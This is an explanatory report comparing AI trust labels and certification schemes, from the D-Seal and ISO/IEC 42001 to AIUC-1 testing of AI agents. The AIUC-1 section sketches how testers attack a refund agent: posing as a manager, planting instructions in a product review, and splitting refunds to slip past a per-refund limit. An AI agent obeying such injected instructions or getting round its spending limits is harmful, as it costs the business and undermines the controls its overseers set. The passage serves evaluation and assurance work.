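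A university can reasonably infer from the seal that UNIwise has organised its IT security and thought about its use of data. This is useful because an exam platform holds personal data about thousands of students and a leak could come from any part of the company. A certificate for one AI feature would not cover an employee who opens a malicious email or a supplier that stores data carelessly.

But the platform also uses facial recognition in online exams. The university would want to know how often the software fails to recognise a student, whether it fails more often for students with darker skin, and what happens to a student it wrongly flags. The seal doesn't provide this information, so the university would have to ask UNIwise. The company may have good answers, and may have looked for them because of the heading on data and model quality.

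In UNIwise's *'Building trustworthiness in data and AI'*, co-founder Rasmus Blok calls this use of facial recognition low-risk because it is a function "where the AI guides us, and does not make our decisions". He wanted the D-Seal to become a European standard that would identify smaller businesses as low-risk under the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. Labelling a whole company this way would be a mistake, because risk under the Act depends largely on what a system is for, and one company might sell software in different risk categories. The version the EU adopted in 2024 lists AI for detecting prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk, but software that only confirms a student's identity may fall outside that category.

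Trust Stamp's case leaves more questions unanswered. The company provides AI-driven identity checks and facial biometrics for banking, government and humanitarian work, and has marketed biometric monitoring devices for the American justice system. Jonathan Patscheider, president of its Danish branch, said the evaluation proved its "unwavering commitment to responsible digital practices". He also warned that in humanitarian work, biometric data could put vulnerable people at serious risk, and urged aid organisations to collect as little as possible.

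The warning is sound, but the seal is weak evidence that Trust Stamp's products avoid the danger. Biometric Update's article, which relies on the company's press release, gives no error rates and does not specify whether the evaluation covered the whole international group or only the Danish branch. The people most exposed to mistakes, such as a refugee whom a scanner fails to recognise at a food distribution point, also cannot choose a supplier by its label.

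### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

Switzerland's Digital Trust Label differs from the D-Seal in both what it covers and who does the audit. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a foundation, created it for individual digital services, such as an app or a website, rather than whole companies. An independent auditor checks the service against a public catalogue, and the service must meet every criterion to receive the label. An earlier edition of the catalogue had 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users.

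A Swiss label on an exam platform would therefore apply to the platform itself, and an auditor independent of both the vendor and the label's owner would have examined it. This removes two of the D-Seal's main weaknesses, but it does not guarantee that anyone has tested the AI. The *2024 Digital Trust Criteria Catalogue* (2024) requires, among other things, that a service using AI have clear policies for protecting data from design and model building through operation and monitoring. An auditor could confirm that such policies exist and that staff follow them without learning how often the AI is wrong.

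Consumers may read more into the label than that. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *RAND Europe featuring the Digital Trust Label* compares labels of this kind to energy and food labels, and describes them as a way to tell consumers that an AI product is reliable and safe. But an energy label reports a measured quantity, such as how much electricity a fridge uses, while the D-Seal's requirement on AI data policies is not based on any comparable measurement.

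### Whether labels change people's trust

The Danish scheme's backers expected consumers to respond to a label. A survey by the Danish Business Authority and the competition authority found that more than 80 per cent of consumers would avoid a company they suspected of handling data irresponsibly, and 65 per cent said that a label would influence their choice. These answers are about intentions, and it is easy to favour responsible companies in a survey. /KL.7's own user tests also gave reason for caution, because the prototype's design did not make fully clear to consumers what the label covered.

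Scharowski and colleagues studied the effect more directly in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 others about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. Survey participants said they trusted an AI system more, and were more willing to use it, when it had a certification label. The effect was larger when the stakes were high.

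The study measured what people said about situations described to them, so it does not show how they would behave with a real product after using it for a month. A label also helps people only if it raises their trust more in systems that deserve it than in systems that don't. To test this, researchers would have to vary the quality of the AI as well as the presence of the label.

The interviews showed that labels could ease people's worries about privacy and data protection, but worries about how well the model performed were harder to address. The D-Seal's criteria are similarly uneven, with detailed requirements for protecting data and only a few headings on whether the AI works. The danger is that customers who are reassured about data protection will also assume that the AI works, especially in high-stakes uses, where the label raised trust the most.

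## The Responsible AI Institute's certification and its Canadian pilot

The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit based in Austin, Texas, designed a certificate for individual AI systems in high-stakes uses such as lending and hiring. It published the design in 2022, and the Standards Council of Canada (SCC), an accreditation body, then included the scheme in a pilot at a Canadian bank. The institute itself gave the bank's software a provisional certificate. No public record shows that an accreditation body has approved the scheme or that any system holds a full certificate under it. The institute now offers other assessments, which lead to badges.

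### Six dimensions and 89 questions

The certificate was to cover one AI system in one use. In an interview with Cybersecurity Law Report (2023), Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, then the institute's director of partnerships, compared it to green-building certification, which rates a building and not the property company behind it.

In the Responsible AI Institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program Guidebook* (2022), the questions fall under six dimensions:

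- **System operations:** what the system is for, the quality of its data and how far people oversee it.
- **Explainability and interpretability:** whether people can learn why the system reached a result and challenge it.
- **Accountability:** who oversees the system's development and use.
- **Consumer protection:** how the system could harm people, and how the company protects their data.
- **Bias and fairness:** the team's expertise, its training and its tests for bias.
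- **Robustness:** how the system copes with attacks, unusual cases and gradual changes in the data.

The Responsible AI Institute adapts the questions to each use, starting with the harms the system could cause. For automated lending, it identified risks with an unnamed financial institution. One risk, according to the institute's *The Responsible AI Certification Program White Paper* (2022), is that an opaque system may make it harder for customers to spot mistakes in the amount or price of a loan. The institute then adds, changes or removes questions and adjusts the scores and the documents required.

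An applicant must first show that it can supply the necessary documents. An auditor then asks the questions (89 in the 2022 version) and checks the answers against the documents. Each answer earns 0, 1, 3 or 5 points, which the institute labels "needs improvement", "satisfactory", "good" and "excellent".

To pass, a system must earn at least half the available points in every dimension, so strong security cannot make up for a failure on fairness. The total score determines the level: Certified from 50 per cent, Silver from 60, Gold from 70 and Platinum from 80. On questions worth five points, a system rated "satisfactory" throughout would earn only 20 per cent and fail, while one rated "good" throughout would earn 60 per cent and a Silver certificate.

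### Two questions from the hiring version

The institute released eight of the 89 questions, in a version for hiring, in the Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Program Scheme Document (Sample)* (2022). For one of them, the auditor asks how much human support the AI system involves:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Full human support for all aspects | 5 |
| Some human support for all aspects | 3 |
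| Some human support for most aspects | 1 |
| No human support for most aspects | 1 |
| No human support for any aspect | 0 |

The applicant must supply documentation showing how automated the system is, and where and how much people support it. A company that uses a program to rank job candidates could submit a process diagram in which a recruiter reviews every ranking. The diagram would be evidence that this control exists, but the recruiter might never change a ranking. A system with no human support could still pass this dimension by scoring well on other questions, such as those on data quality.

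Another question covers safeguards for unusual cases and extreme scenarios. The applicant can select any of seven, each worth 3 points. One is third-party adversarial testing, in which outsiders try to make the system fail. Others include "preventive and precautionary measures" and ongoing research into the latest tools. As evidence, the institute requires documentation of how the applicant analysed and implemented the safeguards, including a rigorous analysis of possible threats.

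The institute does not explain how the auditor should combine several selections. If the points add up, an applicant could earn 18 out of 21 without any outside test. If the guidebook's limit of 5 points per question applies, any two safeguards would earn full marks. In either case, independent testing counts for no more than the applicant's own research.

The sample's only question on bias is whether a team member has expertise in employment discrimination. A "yes" earns 3 points, and the evidence is a profile of that person's education, training or experience. That person may well notice problems others would miss, but the profile is not evidence of how the program treats applicants. The full assessment also covers bias testing, so the sample is not enough to judge how much weight the scheme gives to measured results.

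### Who would issue the certificates

The institute intended to own the scheme and leave certification to others. According to Cybersecurity Law Report, accredited firms that met ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, would license the scheme, and the accounting firm EY was a likely licensee. These firms would have decided on each certificate instead of the institute, which depends on its corporate members for funding.

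The guidebook gives the institute a larger role. The institute trains auditors in the scheme and calls them "accredited", although it is not an accreditation body. An applicant that disputes its result must first complain to the firm that assessed it, and the institute settles any dispute that remains. If the firm takes more than 120 days to decide, the applicant wins automatically.

The auditor must reassess a certified system every year, and the new score replaces the old one. A system that fails loses its certificate for at least six months, and its owner cannot switch auditors during the suspension, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A company that displays the logo on its website must also identify the certified system and explain that the certificate does not cover the whole organisation.

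The institute's maturity assessments do not lead to a certificate. One rates a company's AI policies, leadership, training, documentation and purchasing, and another rates AI suppliers in the same areas. Companies can also use the system-level questions without seeking certification. In his slides for the US regulator, *Presentation to Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Shankar (2023) recommended self-assessment for low-risk systems, a workshop and second-party review for medium-risk ones, and an accredited audit for high-risk ones. By spring 2023 the institute had run dozens of workshops, according to Lefaivre Škopac, but its first certification pilot was still under way.

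### Two assessments of one bank

According to its *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) wanted to use the pilot to prepare to accredit firms that would certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, then a draft standard for managing AI. SCC wanted to find out whether assessors could apply the draft consistently, how well the requirements prepared companies for certification, and whether this kind of certification could support federal AI policy. It also wanted to help refine a scheme for certifying individual AI systems, and chose the Responsible AI Institute's.

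ATB Financial, a bank in Alberta with nearly 800,000 clients, agreed to two assessments. In the first, EY examined how the bank managed AI. ATB began by completing the Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which scores an algorithm's risks and the measures taken against them. EY turned the draft standard into specific controls and compared them with ATB's practices. After making improvements, ATB repeated the government assessment and scored higher on reducing risk.

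SCC saw this as a sign of a potential link between certification and better risk management. The evidence is thin because the pilot involved only one company and had no comparison group. EY also helped ATB meet the requirements. SCC points out that a certification body would normally only assess whether a company met them. The improvement may therefore have come from EY's advice rather than from the standard or the prospect of a certificate.

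The second assessment used the institute's scheme. ATB chose its "Next Best Conversation" system, which suggests to staff what they might discuss with a customer. The Responsible AI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes three steps:

1. The institute studied the system and its possible effects, consulted experts and adapted the questions.
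2. ATB answered the questions and supplied documents. The institute asked for clarification where necessary, and the company Fairly AI helped to test and evaluate controls that needed additional expertise.
3. After a final deadline for documents, the institute scored the answers and evidence.

The system received a "provisional" certification. The institute did not explain the term or give the system's score when it announced the result, and SCC's report does not mention the certification.

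The pilot was a limited test that did not cover a lending program or show whether an outside certification body could apply the scheme. In SCC's account, the institute assessed a recommender system at ATB, and EY assessed only the bank's management of AI. Cybersecurity Law Report had instead described EY as using the institute's questions to assess automated lending there. ATB had picked the recommender system partly because it directly affected customers and could raise ethical risks. Yet the participants classed it as "low-risk, low agency" and adjusted the required scores to match. Under Shankar's recommendations, a low-risk system would have needed only a self-assessment.

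The institute was also not a detached assessor. ATB was a member and had built its responsible-AI practice with the institute's support. During the pilot the institute could not coach ATB or Fairly AI, a useful safeguard, but it still wrote and adapted the questions, scored the answers and awarded the certification. It had no formal auditor, and SCC concluded that trained assessors could improve the process next time.

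### What the participants learned

The institute removed or changed about five of roughly 100 questions. This suggests that ATB could understand and answer most of them, but it isn't evidence that the questions can be used to distinguish good systems from bad ones. SCC could have tested that by giving assessors a second system with known faults and checking whether it failed the assessment.

The institute had trouble deciding which controls should apply to a given system and what range of performance was acceptable. SCC also found it hard to define what a certificate should cover, because an AI system may change after the assessment. ATB sometimes could not tell whether it had to provide all the evidence listed in the draft standard, or which requirements applied to the organisation and which to the product.

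EY and ATB found it hardest to establish whether the bank had a complete list of its AI models, because staff outside the usual technical teams may build their own and others come in software bought from suppliers. ATB also found it hard to make sure that suppliers developed AI responsibly, even though it had policies for managing the risks of suppliers' models.

EY's experience showed a possible obstacle to the institute's licensing plan. Accounting firms must follow their local professional codes, and SCC warned that these codes could impede the firms' work as ISO assessors. SCC suggested that professional and standards bodies resolve such conflicts.

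### No public approval of the scheme

In June 2022, the institute's white paper described the lending scheme as formally under review by SCC, with a joint review by SCC and its American and British counterparts to follow. But the institute's announcement of the pilot, made at about the same time, described the scheme as already based on a joint review with those counterparts. By spring 2023, Cybersecurity Law Report expected SCC to approve the scheme that summer.

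No public record shows that any of the three bodies did so, or that any certification body has issued a certificate under the scheme. In its report, SCC praises the scheme as a detailed tool in an area without international standards, but the next steps it lists concern ISO/IEC 42001. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) reports that SCC then built an accreditation programme for that standard and accredited its first certification body, MHM Advisory. Canada's pilot led to accredited certification of how organisations manage AI, but there is no public equivalent for the AI systems themselves.

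### RAISE Pathways and TrustX

In February 2025 the Responsible AI Institute announced a shift from policy work to practical tools, including a programme called RAISE Pathways. The institute's *Verification Badges* describes RAISE Pathways as certification of an organisation's governance programme. An organisation assesses its own maturity, implements the institute's framework, completes training and undergoes "independent verification". It then receives a badge and a listing in a public registry. The chip maker AMD has earned a badge for organisational AI governance.

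Some uses of RAISE Pathways seem to go beyond governance. The institute reports using the programme to validate a generative AI system at one of Britain's four largest banks, which it does not name. A buyer who sees a badge should therefore check whether it covers an organisation or a particular system.

TrustX is closer to the 2022 scheme because it covers individual AI systems, especially agents, which can take actions such as making payments. The institute classifies the system's risk, determines which controls it needs, checks that they exist and work, and issues a score and a badge. The client also receives a file of evidence for auditors and regulators. A health version launched in Britain in December 2025, and the institute announced one for finance in June 2026.

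The institute has a more direct role in TrustX than it planned for the earlier certificate. It confirms the evidence and awards the badge itself, and it offers TrustX only to members. The institute says Large Enterprise members can have up to two priority agents verified, while the top membership tier covers a whole portfolio. Other firms can license the controls, but the assurance they offer clients is still "RAI Institute-confirmed". The institute does not mention accreditation when describing TrustX or the RAISE badges.

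The Responsible AI Institute's *From AI Ambition to AI Assurance* tells prospective clients that "your regulator recognizes" the TrustX badge. It lists laws, standards and official guidance that TrustX follows, but names no regulator that accepts the badge as proof of compliance.

The Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched the TrustX Assurance Lab on 10 November 2026 to test whether AI agents stay within defined boundaries. For a payments agent, testers could submit invoices above its spending limit and count how many it paid. That would be much stronger evidence than a document describing the limit, if the institute disclosed what the testers tried and how often the agent failed.

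## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, which EY tried out in draft at ATB Financial, took effect in December 2023. AI developers such as Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have since been certified under it. These management-system certificates concern how an organisation works, not how well its AI products perform.

### What an AI management system contains

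The standard, ISO's *Information technology* (2023), defines a management system as the parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, and the processes for achieving them. In practice this means written rules, regular reviews, records and people with assigned duties. Organisations of any size that provide or use AI can apply the standard. It has the same structure as ISO 9001, on quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, so a company that follows either can extend its existing management system. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted ISO's text unchanged.

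If the company that sells the loan-scoring program wants a certificate, its top management must write an AI policy that commits the company to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement. Management must also make someone responsible for keeping the AI management system in line with the standard and for reporting on how it performs.

The company then sets its risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It might decide, for example, that the program may wrongly refuse up to 5 per cent of people who would have repaid. For each risk it identifies, it assesses the possible consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, and estimates the likelihood where it can. It then compares the result with its criteria. It chooses controls for the risks it wants to reduce and puts them in a treatment plan. Designated managers must approve the plan and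 accept the remaining risk.

An AI system impact assessment focuses on the people the program could affect. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, so the company might have to consider what would happen if a landlord used its loan scores to choose tenants.

Once the program is in use, the company monitors and measures the results, carries out internal audits, and has top management review the whole system. When the company finds a failure, it must correct the failure and deal with its cause. If reviewers have been approving refusals without reading them, for example, the company would have to reopen those cases, find out why it happened, perhaps because each reviewer had 400 cases a day, and change that.

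Companies choose their own methods under the standard. ISO states that the document "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and the standard sets no maximum error rate or measure of fairness.

### Annex A and the statement of applicability

Annex A of the standard lists controls that organisations can use to manage AI. Mohandas, in a post for the network Women in CyberSecurity, counts 38 of them under nine objectives. RiskProfs' *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List* gives their subjects, including AI policies, responsibilities, impact assessment, system development, data, transparency and relations with suppliers. One control, quoted in Aviso Consultancy's *Assessing societal impacts of AI systems*, requires the organisation to "assess and document the potential societal impacts" of its AI systems. A company could meet this control even if the impact it documents is large. Its risk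 criteria determine whether it then has to reduce that impact.

An organisation does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It decides which controls it needs to address its risks, checks them against the annex for omissions, and adds its own where the annex is not enough. It records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives the reason for each inclusion and exclusion. A bank that buys a loan program and develops no AI itself could reasonably leave out some controls on developing AI systems.

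An organisation may also exclude a control because its own risk assessment found it unnecessary. An error in that assessment can therefore lead to a mistaken exclusion that looks justified in the statement of applicability. Including a control doesn't guarantee that it works, either. In a note to its definition of "control", ISO warns that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect".

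A buyer usually sees only the certificate, which gives the version of the statement of applicability but not its contents. Two companies could therefore hold identically worded certificates even if one applies all 38 controls and the other excludes ten. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) advises buyers to ask for the statement, or at least the list of excluded controls. Tesseract sells checks on suppliers' claims about AI governance, so it benefits when buyers doubt those claims, but the advice is sound.

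### From the first documents to the certificate

NABCB, India's accreditation board for certification bodies, sets out the audit procedure in a checklist, the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The checklist reproduces the general rules for certifying management systems and the additional rules for AI from ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO published in July 2025.

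In stage 1, the auditor mainly reviews the policy, the risk assessment and the other documents that the standard requires, and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. The auditor must also warn the company about anything that could count as a failure in stage 2, and the company can fix it before then. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*, stage 1 typically takes only one or two days.

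In stage 2 the auditor checks whether the management system works in practice and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. This stage usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope, according to the Cloud Security Alliance article.

If the company has not met a requirement, the auditor records a nonconformity, naming the requirement and the evidence. The auditor may not suggest the cause or the solution, so the company has to analyse the cause itself and propose a remedy within a set time. IEEE's rule is less strict, as a CertifAIEd assessor comments on the evidence while the applicant is still preparing it.

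The certification body must verify that the company has corrected any major nonconformity before issuing a certificate. If that takes more than six months from the end of stage 2, the body must repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have known minor faults that it has promised to fix.

### Surveillance and renewal

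A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a surveillance audit in each of the first two years, the first within 12 months of its decision to certify. These audits need not cover the whole system, but each must review the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, any changes, and what it did about earlier nonconformities. After a satisfactory audit, the body may keep the certificate in force on the lead auditor's conclusion alone. NABCB's checklist allows this only if the lead auditor must refer serious problems to someone outside the audit team and the body monitors its auditors' reports.

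AWS reported in November 2025 that it had passed its first surveillance audit with no findings, meaning that the auditors recorded no failures in what they examined. Its certificate, announced a year earlier, covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe.

In the third year the auditor reviews the whole system again, along with its record over the previous cycle. If the certificate expires, the company has six months to complete the outstanding work. After that, it must repeat at least the stage 2 audit. The certification body can visit at short notice after a complaint, and must suspend a company that seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements or refuses its regular audits.

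### What the auditor samples

The rules list three ways to gather evidence: interviewing people, observing them at work, and reviewing documents and records. The auditor applies these to a sample. At the loan company, an auditor might pick three of its twelve AI systems, ask for the risk assessment of each, and interview the managers who accepted the remaining risk. The auditor might then follow 20 customer complaints from arrival to resolution. At the closing meeting, the auditor must tell the company that the conclusions are uncertain because the evidence was a sample.

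A sample also depends on the list the auditor draws it from. EY and ATB found that a complete list of AI models is hard to compile, and an auditor is unlikely to choose a model that isn't on the list.

None of the three methods requires the auditor to run the AI system. The list is open-ended, so an auditor could ask to submit test applications to the loan program, but the rules don't require this. The company may also withhold source code and raw data as confidential. The certification body must then decide whether it can audit the management system adequately without them, and postpone the audit if it cannot.

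The auditor also has to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives it set for its AI management system. If one objective is to keep wrongful refusals below 5 per cent, the auditor should ask for the company's figures and how it obtained them. But the company ran the test itself, and if it measured wrongful refusals only among customers with long credit histories, the figure could be accurate and still be no guide to how young applicants are treated. A knowledgeable auditor might notice this, but not by checking only that the test had taken place.

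NABCB's checklist also notes that a certification audit of this kind "is not a legal compliance audit". The auditor considers whether the company has a process for meeting its legal obligations, not whether it has met them.

### Reading two certificates

Automation Anywhere, an American company that sells software for automating office work, publishes its certificate. A-LIGN (2025), the certification body, describes the scope in some detail:

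| Item | On the certificate | What a buyer can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Automation Anywhere, Inc. | The certificate belongs to this company and not to its suppliers |
| Activity | An AI management system "supporting" the listed products | A-LIGN certified the management of the products, not the products |
| Products | All AI-based automation products, platforms and solutions delivered to customers, including AI agents and features of Automation 360 and Process Discovery | The scope is broad and refers to no versions |
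| Models | The company's own models, and outside language models from Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex and two AWS services | The scope includes how the company manages its use of outside models |
| Decision | 21 October 2025, by A-LIGN Compliance and Security, Inc. | The first surveillance audit was due within 12 months |

The row on models is the easiest to misread. A-LIGN did not certify OpenAI or Google, and a customer cannot learn from this certificate how their models behave. The product description is also broad. If Automation Anywhere had released a new AI agent in November 2025, the description would have covered it, although no auditor could have seen how the company managed it until the next visit.

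The certificate also refers to "ISO/IEC 170201-1", presumably a misprint for ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems. A buyer should ask which accreditation body accredited A-LIGN for ISO/IEC 42001 because, as Tesseract Academy warns, accreditation for information security does not carry over.

The certificate of Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, covers how the company uses AI tools. Its certification body, LL-C (2026), gives the scope as the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting, and in the company's internal processes. Automation Anywhere's certificate is about a company that sells AI tools, but both companies can truthfully advertise that they are certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

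LL-C's certificate gives more of the audit's history. It cites the second version of Auditdata's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, LL-C made its decision a week later, and the certificate runs until 8 April 2029. As ISO/IEC 42006 requires, the certificate also states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Auditdata may mention the certificate on its website but may not put the mark on its software.

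### Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced its certification in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). The certification body was Schellman, which the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited for this work. AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* name the same two bodies. Anthropic's certificate came six months before ISO/IEC 42006 was published, so Schellman's accreditation at that point rested on more general rules for certification bodies.

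The announcement does not give the certificate's scope, but refers readers to the certificate itself in the company's online Trust Center. Anthropic's help pages list ISO/IEC 42001 in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its programming interface, and deal with consumer products in another article. This separation does not establish whether the certificate covers the consumer version of Claude. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), describes the standard but omits both the certificate's scope and the name of the certification body.

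In its announcement, Anthropic calls the certification independent validation of a framework for identifying and reducing risk, and lists "rigorous testing and monitoring" among the framework's key elements. Certification under this standard is evidence that Schellman examined how Anthropic manages AI, including the testing that Anthropic does or commissions, but not that Schellman tested Claude.

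### How many organisations hold one

There is no reliable public total of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for such figures, but the latest edition covers 16 standards, not including ISO/IEC 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports 1,474,118 valid certificates for ISO 9001 and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001. These figures give some idea of how widely management-system certification can spread.

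The British certification body BSI, which sells ISO/IEC 42001 audits, found that 26 per cent of business leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with the standard, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*. This figure is weak evidence of how many organisations are certified, because an organisation can align with the standard without being audited.

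The known holders include model developers, cloud providers, software companies and firms that only use AI. They differ in how much of their business they submit for certification. BDO's *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* explains that an organisation may include all its AI services from the start or begin with a core set and add more later. According to Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023*, the company's certification covers its AI platform, its Agentforce agents and Slack AI. A company may also hold a certificate that its website does not list. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), for example, matches its business products to three other audit programmes but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001, so the page is weak evidence about whether OpenAI is certified.

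### Does a good process make a safe system?

The main objection to ISO/IEC 42001 is that it lets the organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, one lender might set its limit for wrongful refusals at 5 per cent and another at 15 per cent. Both could be certified if they write down their limits, measure their programs, act when they exceed the limits and keep good records, even though the second lender's customers could be three times as likely to be wrongly refused. The standard constrains this choice by requiring the lenders to consider the consequences for individuals, take account of the law and have a manager accept the remaining risk. But it gives auditors no figure they could use to tell the second lender that its limit is too high.

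A company with strict criteria can also run its process well and still release a harmful program. It may keep all its records in order, test for bias by sex and age, and find none, but never think to test how the program treats people who recently arrived from abroad.

Defenders of the standard reasonably reply that a certificate for version 3 of a program is worth little once version 4 appears, whereas a management system covers how the company approves each new version. It also covers problems that no test of a single product would find, such as complaints that nobody reads or a supplier that changes its model without notice. After something has gone wrong, an auditor can look for the cause in the management system, since ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the system responsible.

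The disagreement is largely about the factual question of whether organisations with certified processes cause less harm. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of organisations certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with similar uncertified ones. The standard is so new that no certificate has yet run its full three years. The closest evidence is from the Canadian pilot, in which one bank improved its score while receiving advice from EY.

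Research on older standards is more informative. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, reduced their emissions more than the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for each facility's history and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

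The evidence on whether ISO 9001 reduces harm is more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much more likely to survive, and the survivors' sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. This is perhaps unsurprising, because ISO 9001 covers the quality of what a company supplies, not the safety of its workers.

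The pollution study is the closer parallel to AI, and it supports the defenders' case, because ISO 14001, like ISO/IEC 42001, certifies a process and lets the organisation set many of its own goals. But the facilities in that study were subject to the Clean Air Act, and their emissions could be measured in tonnes. Most AI developers choose both what to measure and what result to accept, so the same kind of certificate may well have less effect on them.

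At least one certification body, the first that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, sees a need for more than process. It writes in Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that customers, regulators and investors increasingly expect evidence from "more technical-first standards like AIUC-1" as well. It also mentions bias scores and measurements of how a model's performance drifts over time, which do not appear on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

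## AIUC-1 and BSI's 2026 schemes: testing the system itself

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which act through software tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC-1 requires outsiders to test the agent at least every three months, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets an auditor certify a company without running its AI. AIUC also sells insurance for agents. Neely (2026) reported in *AIUC $40m* that the company had raised $40 million.

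### Six categories of risk

In July 2026, the standard had 51 requirements in six categories. They appear in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted that month to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and others that it "may" have.

| Category | Requirements | Example of a "should" | Example of a "may" |
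|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep each customer's data separate | Give each agent its own verifiable identity |
| Security | 10 | Restrict the agent to approved services | Run the agent's code in an isolated environment |
| Safety | 12 | Block offensive, biased or deceptive output | Measure how well the safeguards against harm perform |
| Reliability | 4 | Cap the transactions an agent can make | Require a person to approve high-risk actions |
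| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each major change | Make logs tamper-evident |
| Society | 2 | Supply the model developer's test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Block requests for help with cyberattacks |

The "mays" appear to be the optional controls, since AIUC describes human approval of sensitive actions as "supplemental". At least five whole requirements are also optional, covering flagging risky output for human review, monitoring risks, letting users pause or stop the agent, quality management, and documents that explain the system.

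In principle, then, an agent could be certified even if nobody approves its riskiest actions and its users cannot stop it, although the company would still need a plan for limiting the damage after a failure. Omitting these two controls may be reasonable for an agent that looks up opening hours, but it would be hard to defend for one that moves money.

The society category has the least independent evidence, mainly tests that the developer of the underlying model has already run. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can therefore submit that developer's results. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society categories, where documents alone can satisfy some requirements.

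### How testers attack an agent

Outside auditors check the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests, then reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman, which certified Anthropic's management system, was the first auditor AIUC approved. The British certification body BSI also audits for the scheme. Its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as assessing governance, policies, processes and operational controls. AIUC calls its auditors "accredited", but Zeltser points out that AIUC accredits them itself.

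Six of the 51 requirements call for outside tests. Testers check whether the agent resists attacks, produces harmful output, strays outside its intended subject, states falsehoods as fact or misuses its tools. They also test for any other high-risk output the company has identified for its agent.

AIUC gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. If an online shop let its agent refund up to €50, the auditor would examine the refund limit, the records of past refunds, and the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools. This would show that the controls exist and give some evidence that they operate.

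A tester would then try to defeat them, perhaps by posing as a manager and demanding €500, or by hiding an instruction in a product review that the agent will read (prompt injection). The tester might also request eleven refunds of €45 on one order. If the limit applies to each refund separately, the agent would pay out €495 without breaking its written rule. An auditor who saw only the €50 limit in the settings could easily miss this.

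AIUC-1 testing involves thousands of simulated attacks. According to *What is AIUC-1*, an explainer from the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, each simulation is modelled on a real AI incident.

### What counts as a pass

AIUC's July text sets no maximum failure rate. For most of the outside tests, it calls for qualified assessors, quarterly testing, and records of the results and the company's response. ElevenLabs says the process produces pass and fail rates for each category of risk. But unless AIUC applies limits not in the text, an agent that fails under one attack in 50 could hold the same certificate as one that fails under one in 5,000.

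A single limit would not suit every agent, because a wrong payment matters more than a wrong answer about opening hours. But AIUC could publish limits for different kinds of agent, or state on each certificate which limit it applied. In its recommendations for banks, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that evidence about a high-risk system may include the "acceptance criteria" for its tests, and readers of an AIUC-1 certificate need the same information.

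Even a perfect score leaves some risk. Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If one attack in 1,000 worked, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers could therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the true success rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, someone who automated 10,000 attempts would succeed about ten times. The calculation assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones, but a capable attacker will look for one the testers did not try.

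### Fieldguide's certified agents

Fieldguide sells AI software to audit and advisory firms. When Fieldguide (2026) announced its AIUC-1 certification in May, it already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. These gave customers evidence about how the company managed AI and protected its systems, but less about how its agents behaved under attack.

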